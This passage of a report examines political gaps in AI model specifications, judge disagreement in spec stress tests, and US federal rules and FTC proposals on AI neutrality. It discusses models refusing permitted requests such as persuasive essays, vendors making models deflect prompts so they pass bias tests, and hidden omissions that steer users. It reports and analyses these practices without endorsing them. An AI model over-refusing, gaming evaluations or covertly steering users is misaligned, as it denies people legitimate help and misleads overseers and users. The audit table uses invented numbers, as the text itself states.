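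The rules can also omit a common case. The Oversight Board notes that many companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, tell users not to break local laws, but this doesn't settle whether a model should help someone in Brisbane write a flyer that would be illegal in Bangkok. The Board's tests suggest that several models apply the foreign law in such cases.

### Stress-testing a specification

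Researchers have begun to automate the search for such gaps. In the largest effort, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "national sovereignty" and "diplomatic cooperation". They sampled 150,000 random pairs of these values and had models write requests for which an assistant could not fully satisfy both. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value, because opinionated users are harder to answer. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

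Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a seven-point scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed each reply on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values produced the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high. If six models score 5 and six score 2, for example, every score is 1.5 away from the average of 3.5, so the standard deviation is 1.5 and the request meets the threshold.

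Models trained on the same clear rule should behave alike, so a request they answer differently may fall in a gap in the rules. To test this, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models' replies against the Model Spec. They gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had each model assess whether a reply complied, and used the majority verdict. The table shows results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind, counting replies of uncertain compliance as failures.

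| Scenarios | All five models complied | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Some increase in failures is unsurprising, because when five models respond differently, at least one is likely to break a rule. The last column, which shows how often all five failed, is better evidence of gaps in the rules, because if very different replies all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable reply. All five failed 9.7% of the time at the highest levels of disagreement, compared with 0.7% at the lowest.

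But the judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 replies, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.42. By OpenAI's own standard, a substantive rule should let one reader write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking it. On these deliberately difficult requests, three capable models often failed to meet that standard.

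In one case, the judges o3 and Claude disagreed about an omission. A parent had asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 rated the reply compliant because everything in it was accurate. Claude rated it a violation because leaving out two well-established theories made it factually unreliable. Both readings are defensible. OpenAI treats "selective emphasis or omission" as a way of steering users, but here the user had asked for the omission, although the children would be the ones missing the material.

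The judges can also agree on a verdict that the rules don't clearly support. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a violation of the rules on presenting any perspective and avoiding no topic. They compare it with an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The comparison is weak because the vaccine essay, unlike the business plan, can't be entirely true. The problem is more likely that OpenAI's rules cover opinions and facts but don't clearly cover requests for a persuasive essay built on a false claim. Refusing such essays affects Republicans more, since scepticism about vaccines is now more common among them.

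Searching for disagreement between models will miss a gap that they all fill in the same partisan way. In this case, all the models refused, and the researchers found the problem only because they also checked compliance.

In another case, a user wanted to build weapons for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer forms of self-protection, while others offered nothing, and the judges passed them all. Political essays could have the same problem. If a model writes eight paragraphs when asked to argue against photo ID but only three sentences when asked to argue for it, each reply alone may comply with a rule to write what the user asked for.

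Zhang and colleagues included politics among the sensitive topics they labelled, but they didn't compare left-wing and right-wing requests. Their results show that a detailed specification has many gaps, but not which party they favour. The models they tested are also well over a year old.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether models follow their developers' written rules. The researchers broke companies' published guidelines into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had the companies' own models judge the replies. A company would find it hard to dispute the standard when its own model finds a violation of its own rule. Across 16 models from six developers, the researchers found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

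In March 2026, OpenAI released a similar set of tests, Model Spec Evals, which covers as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a few examples each. Both projects can detect when a model breaks a written rule, but they can't identify rules that are missing.

### How a gap reaches the scores

OpenAI's political bias test shows how a gap in a specification can affect a test based on it. For each question, OpenAI wrote reference replies to show what the Model Spec means by objectivity, then used them to develop the grader's instructions. The grader checks for one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". If the Model Spec doesn't settle whether a view is legitimate, whoever wrote the reference reply had to decide, and the grader's instructions may reflect that decision.

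If the writer of the reference reply considered opposition to mail-in voting a fringe view and left it out, ChatGPT could leave it out too and still score well, because the test compares its reply with the reference. A conservative reader would notice the missing argument, but the published score wouldn't show it.

A model's own tendencies also affect its answers when the rules don't settle a case. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while Gemini tended toward emotional depth and OpenAI's models and Grok toward efficiency. They found no clear pattern by company on social equity and justice, so two assistants from the same company could handle an unsettled question about inequality quite differently.

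### Proposals for finding omissions

There is little published work on political omissions in written AI rules. The proposals below were designed mainly to find other things, but each could find some of these omissions.

| Proposal | Who made it | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Study the replies on which graders disagree, then add definitions, examples or rules for edge cases | Zhang and colleagues | Gaps that every grader fills in the same way |
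| Test each statement in the specification | *SpecEval*, OpenAI | Rules that nobody wrote |
| Collect complaints and confusing cases from the public and staff | OpenAI | Omissions that users never notice |
| Check for human rights problems at every stage, from training data to conversations with users | Oversight Board | Party disputes that involve no repressive law |

OpenAI relies heavily on what people report, which works well for refusals, because users see and resent them, but poorly for omissions. OpenAI also deliberately keeps its examples few and tries to choose hard cases near a boundary. Mowshowitz objected that many examples in the February 2025 version were too easy to show where the boundary falls. The October version includes an easy one, "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" The question Americans actually argue about, whether transgender women should compete in women's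 sports, isn't among the 13 examples.

Adding examples to a specification doesn't necessarily improve it, because one that covered every political dispute would be too long for most people to read and would soon be out of date. An audit can check for the three conditions that together make a gap matter: people often ask about the subject, reasonable readers would fill the gap differently, and the model fills it in a way that favours one side.

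### An illustrative audit

The following audit is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses the October 2025 Model Spec because the text is public, but the steps would work on any company's rules.

The auditor first lists every political topic and example in OpenAI's written rules, along with the political direction of each request and the reply OpenAI wants. The auditor then reverses the politics of each example and checks whether the rules make clear how the assistant should reply to the reversed version.

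| Example in the Model Spec | Reversed or neighbouring case | Does the text settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." | "Taxes are good. Change my mind." | Yes, the same rule applies |
| A developer wants replies opposing affirmative action | A developer wants replies supporting it | Yes |
| An argument that Stalin was a good leader | The same for Franco | Mostly, but not how strong the caveat should be |
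| A progressive lecture about Independence Day | A conservative lecture about Pride | Probably, by analogy |
| Tall people in sports | Transgender women in women's sports | Only through general rules on balance |

Reversing the examples reveals fewer serious gaps than one might expect, because most of OpenAI's rules are general enough to cover both directions. An auditor finds more gaps by adding common requests that are close to the examples but not covered by them, such as a one-sentence answer about abortion, a cruel joke about a group with no protected trait, or an essay based on a false claim about an election.

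The auditor then writes pairs of mirrored requests, 200 on ten gaps and, for comparison, 200 on topics that the written rules clearly cover. For the false claim, one user could ask for an essay saying that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election, and another for an essay saying that fraud cost John Kerry the 2004 election.

| Type of topic | Pairs | Uneven pairs | Worse for the right | Worse for the left |
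|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly covered | 200 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| In a gap | 200 | 30 | 24 | 6 |

The assistant treats paired requests unevenly five times as often in areas the written rules don't cover, and most of the uneven pairs disadvantage the right. McNemar's statistic for these gaps is 10.8. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a value at least this large in about one in 1,000 audits. The auditor should also check that the tilt doesn't come from only one or two of the ten gaps.

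Comparing covered topics with uncovered ones tests the rules as well as the model. If the assistant had been just as uneven on the covered topics, that would have suggested the rules were adequate but the model was badly trained, and rewriting the rules would have achieved little. Since it was less uneven on those topics, clearer rules would be a reasonable first remedy.

Finally, readers from the left, right and centre review the gaps. Each reader writes down what the rules require before seeing any of the assistant's replies. If conservatives and liberals agree, the rules are clear enough and the problem has another cause. If they disagree, the company has to decide what it meant. Readers should also be able to add cases, because the auditor's list has gaps too. A conservative might point out that it includes no requests about home schooling, and a socialist might point out that every pair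 of requests was written as if there were only two sides.

The company could then write ten new rules, or it could close several gaps at once by telling the model to apply the same standard to a request as it would if the politics were reversed. This would extend the example of Mike and Maria to Republicans and Democrats. Applying different standards to two requests that differ only in their politics would then be a clear violation, though the instruction wouldn't determine the right answer to either.

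### Choosing between refusing, answering and explaining

A company that finds uneven treatment can decline both sides' requests, grant both, or decline and give a specific reason. The choice matters most for requests close to the boundary of what the rules allow.

| Mirrored requests | Decline both | Answer both | Decline with a specific reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays for and against photo ID | Nobody gets an essay | Both get a good one | There is no obvious reason to give |
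| Flyers against the King of Thailand and Donald Trump | Nobody gets a flyer | Both get one | The company names the law it is applying |
| Essays claiming that fraud decided the 2020 and 2004 elections | Nobody gets an essay | Both get one, with false or unsupported claims | The company names its rule on election falsehoods |

Declining both is the easiest policy to carry out and to check. It also leaves much of what an assistant can do unused, and it conflicts with OpenAI's view that refusing to discuss a controversy is a way of steering people. Like a topic block, it is best kept for questions such as which candidate to vote for.

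Writing an essay for either side on request fits the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is clearly the best policy for disputes about values, such as the one over photo ID requirements. But the evidence may be much stronger for one side, so an honest assistant can't always write two equally strong essays. The company should promise to put equal effort into both.

Fisher and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), explain why no policy will remove the problem completely. People wrote the training data, developers choose what to reward, and users bring their own views to each conversation, so political judgments enter at every stage. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose ways to approximate it. These include refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views, telling users about a reply's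 bias, and having many assistants with different leanings so that no single one dominates.

Companies can use the word "approximate" to excuse almost any result if they say only that they did their best. They have less room to do so when they state what they are approximating, such as the same refusal rate for mirrored requests, and publish how far they fall short. Audits of written rules never finish, partly because each new rule involves another judgment about what is reasonable.

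The Oversight Board wants companies to follow the third policy, declining with a specific reason, when refusals result from laws, company policies or government pressure. It calls on them to give users a "clear and specific notice" that identifies the restriction and the jurisdiction, even when the restriction has influenced a reply without blocking it. A user who asks for a flyer about the King of Thailand would learn that the company was applying Thai law, and could go elsewhere or complain.

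Social media has a precedent for this. In 2024, on the Board's recommendation, Meta began telling users whether it had removed a post because of its own rules or a government request. The Board also wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests, including those that affect training, and to tell businesses that build on their models about safety restrictions.

Notices are harder to provide for a chatbot's refusal than for a deleted post. When Meta removes a post, an employee or a program has applied a particular rule, and the company can record which one. A chatbot's filter or topic block works in much the same way, so the company could provide an accurate notice. But if a model refuses because of behavior it learned in training, there may be no rule to name. The notice should come from the company's records of its rules and filters because, as the Board also warns,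 models' own explanations are unreliable. If no record matches the refusal, the notice should state only that the system declined.

OpenAI's rules would need some changes to allow this. By default, the model keeps the text of developers' instructions private, and when an instruction would otherwise mislead the user, it acknowledges the conflict only in broad terms. Some secrecy is sensible, for example to stop people from working around a rule against chemical weapons, but it is much harder to justify for an instruction to avoid criticising a king.

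The Model Spec already contains a good example of a specific refusal, though the subject is erotica. If a user asks why the assistant won't write any, it should explain that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit it, point to the published text, and offer help with other parts of the story. It shouldn't defend the policy or pretend that the request is shameful. A political refusal could follow the same pattern: "OpenAI's policy on election falsehoods doesn't allow me to write this as fact, but I can explain what the investigations found." The company's assistant would then have to give that reply to Kerry's supporters as well as Trump's.

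Notices help much less with omissions. A company can tell users that it removed a passage because of a law, but if the model never produced one side's best argument, there is no removal to report. Companies can find these omissions only by testing the model with mirrored requests and having people who know the missing argument read the answers.

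## US government rules on ideological neutrality in AI

The US federal government has begun to set rules on political bias in AI. Rules already in force set conditions for the models it buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, has also proposed treating hidden political steering as a way of deceiving consumers, but it has not yet adopted the proposal.

### What agencies can ask of the models they buy

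On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, means developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

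Neither principle mentions refusals. A model that won't name the winner of an election has said nothing untruthful. The word "intentionally" also excludes accidental unevenness, which safety training can cause. The exception for judgments users request covers ordinary persuasive writing, such as an essay for or against photo ID.

The White House budget office explained how to apply the principles in a December 2025 memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo sets a low minimum. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased output. None of this would reveal asymmetric refusals unless the vendor had already tested for them and published the results.

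Agencies may also ask for more, including several things that outside auditors almost never get:

- the system prompt
- the types of output that filters restrict
- the results of bias tests, such as tests with "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics"
- any changes made to comply with the rules of another government, which could mean Thailand's or Colorado's

An agency that asked for all four could often work out why a model refuses. But Vought let each agency decide whether to ask, and did not tell agencies to publish what they learn.

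A vendor that breaks the principles and won't correct the problem can lose its contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Its main requirements apply to vendors, but agencies can add their own instructions to a model they have bought. If officials told the models behind America.gov to avoid "political commentary", Google or xAI would probably not be at fault for the resulting refusals.

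### The contract clause that banned refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, went further in March 2026. Under its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which had clashed with the administration over guardrails and military uses. GSA was therefore probably more concerned with vendors' limits on government operations than with political essays, but its wording covered both.

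The draft also exempted vendors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A vendor could have complied by switching off a filter or rewriting a system prompt, while leaving refusals learned in training in place. This would have given a vendor that wanted to keep a restriction an incentive to train it into the model, where customers have the most trouble finding it.

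GSA dropped the ban on refusals in its second draft, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) dates that draft to June and says the first had met substantial pushback from industry. The June draft was stricter on neutrality, however. The March draft had asked for "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles, and the new one removed this qualifier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

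GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual purchasing regulations. It serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no date yet (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
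|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned | Ban removed | No return of the ban in Will's account |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Must ensure that the model follows them | Ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" mostly gone |
| Factual questions | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful | Must ensure truthfulness | "Reasonable efforts" to respond and prioritise accuracy |
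| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

A wording change in the final clause may matter for refusals. Trump's order requires a model to be truthful "in responding to" factual questions, while the final clause requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to configure the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". Read literally, the clause makes responding part of the duty, so a stock deflection when a user asks who won the 2020 election would be harder to defend. GSA may not have meant this, and "reasonable efforts" gives vendors plenty of leeway. The clause also doesn't entitle users to a persuasive essay, since a request for one isn't a factual question.

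### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's proposal would affect the assistants that the public uses. In December 2025, Trump told the agency to explain how federal law applies when states require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC approved a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), by two votes to none and released it on 1 July. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

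Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, meaning claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes how the FTC applies this to chatbots. Companies advertise their assistants as accurate, as when Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure". Consumers believe the adverts and, according to a figure the FTC cites, more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking. If a company then secretly designs its assistant to put some other goal ahead of accuracy, the product is not what was advertised. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to correct what it regards as "historical injustices" in the facts.

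Honest mistakes are not violations. Neither is blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). But the FTC does not say where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might break the law.

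Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* includes "avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users" among the FTC's examples of hidden steering. An assistant that replies "I do not provide political commentary" at least tells users that it is avoiding the subject. One that deliberately leaves out one side's arguments gives no such notice, so the omission fits the FTC's theory better than an open refusal does. A false claim that the assistant never writes political persuasion might fit best, because users can disprove it by making the same request for the opposing side.

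Companies can avoid liability by disclosing what they do, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what consumers expect.

Complying with state law would not excuse hidden steering. The FTC singles out Colorado, whose revised AI law takes effect in January 2027 with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC argues that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could push companies to distort accurate answers, and that federal law would override a state law that required them to deceive consumers. No court has ruled on that argument.

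Missouri had already tried a similar theory of deception in July 2025, when its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demand letters to four large technology companies, according to *State AGs and Mark Twain Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (2025). His office had asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and objected to "deeply misleading" answers. It wanted to know whether the companies had trained the chatbots to distort history while advertising them as neutral. There is no agreed way to make such a ranking, so an answer the attorney general objects to is weak evidence of deception.

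### The case for the FTC's proposal

CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reports that the FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical. But the America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, wanted the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral, and that people who buy a product advertised as reliable would not expect this.

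The supporters' best point is that users can't protect themselves from uneven treatment they can't see. Sayyed (2026) criticises much of the draft but agrees that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed a system to pursue goals they wouldn't expect.

America First Legal's claim about programming is weaker, because several tests have found that models' answers lean left but none shows that a company intended it. The FTC could investigate intent better than outside auditors, because it can demand internal information. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to report on child safety, and it could presumably order similar reports on political instructions.

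### Free speech and who decides what is neutral

The critics' main objection is constitutional. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, points out that the FTC has long policed commercial speech, which only proposes a transaction and gets less First Amendment protection. Unlike an advert for Claude, Claude's answer to a question about abortion doesn't propose a sale. TechFreedom says the FTC never explains how the First Amendment would let it use its powers over deception to police such answers.

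*The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) adds that the FTC has not identified any deceived consumers. The article also cites two Supreme Court cases that the FTC ignored. In one, the Court gave video games full First Amendment protection. In the other, *Moody v. NetChoice*, it said that a state may not interfere with private companies' speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

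The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that the FTC's proposed policy would restrain speech in advance because of its viewpoint, and that required disclaimers would force companies to speak. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) regards some uses of AI as protected speech or editorial activity and others as neither. On that view, no single theory would cover every chatbot answer.

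The FTC could reply that it only needs to decide whether a company hid what it was doing, not what is true. That works when a company conceals a written rule, such as an instruction to avoid criticising a king, but not for the "historical injustices" example. To call that answer distorted, the FTC would first have to decide what the undistorted answer would be.

David Inserra, Jennifer Huddleston and Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute accuse the FTC of confusing ideological bias with false marketing. They call it absurd to judge an AI model's accuracy the way the agency judges medical claims for dietary supplements. Researchers can use a clinical trial to show whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, but not whether an answer about photo ID is neutral. The comparison is fairer for questions with settled answers, such as who won the 2020 presidential election.

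Critics from both left and right also worried that the Trump administration and later ones could use the policy to impose their own politics on AI. The FTC's draft gives them some reason to worry, because it scrutinises AI companies unevenly. CyberScoop found that the footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times, often as an example of ideological bias, while the draft omits Elon Musk's interventions in Grok's answers, which Musk has admitted. Grok appears only in a citation of an advert that calls it "truth-seeking".

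### Answering, silence or disclosure

Companies will respond to what these rules make costly, which differs from one rule to the next.

| Rule | Reason to answer | Reason to stay silent | Reason to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Little | Refusing both sides can look even-handed in a test with prompt pairs | To the agency, if it asks |
| March draft clause, since abandoned | Strong, for government users | Little | Little |
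| Final GSA clause | Moderate, on factual questions | Moderate, on disputes about values | Vendors must report changes that materially increase bias |
| FTC proposal | Some, because hidden avoidance is risky | Some, if the refusal is open | Strong, to the public |

The final GSA clause pushes vendors towards silence by letting the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Suppose an agency sends a model 1,000 political prompts and suspends any model with more than ten flagged replies. A model that answers everything and has 1.5% of its answers flagged gets 15 flags and fails. If the vendor makes it deflect 400 of the prompts, the same rate gives nine flags among the other 600, and the model passes, though it is no fairer and much less useful. The agency could remove this incentive by counting needless refusals as failures, but the clause doesn't require it to. In the March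 draft, GSA even reserved the right to keep its tests secret from vendors, who would then have to guess what might get them suspended, probably cautiously.

The FTC's approach makes disclosure more attractive, but companies could comply without telling users much. A company might use a banner above every chat to say that the assistant "may prioritise safety and fairness over other goals". The banner would be prominent and persistent, but users would learn much less about a particular reply from it than from the specific notices that the Oversight Board wants.

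A company could also promise less. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to check whether their public statements about accuracy match what they designed their models to do, and the easiest way to fix a mismatch is to delete the statement. Companies could become just as cautious about publishing research and model specifications, since the FTC drew on Anthropic's published research to build its case. A company that publishes detailed accounts of how it shapes its model's political answers gives investigators more to quote than one that publishes nothing. The FTC could make companies less likely to withhold this information by saying in the final policy statement that it will count a published specification in a company's favour, even if it also expects a more prominent notice in the product.
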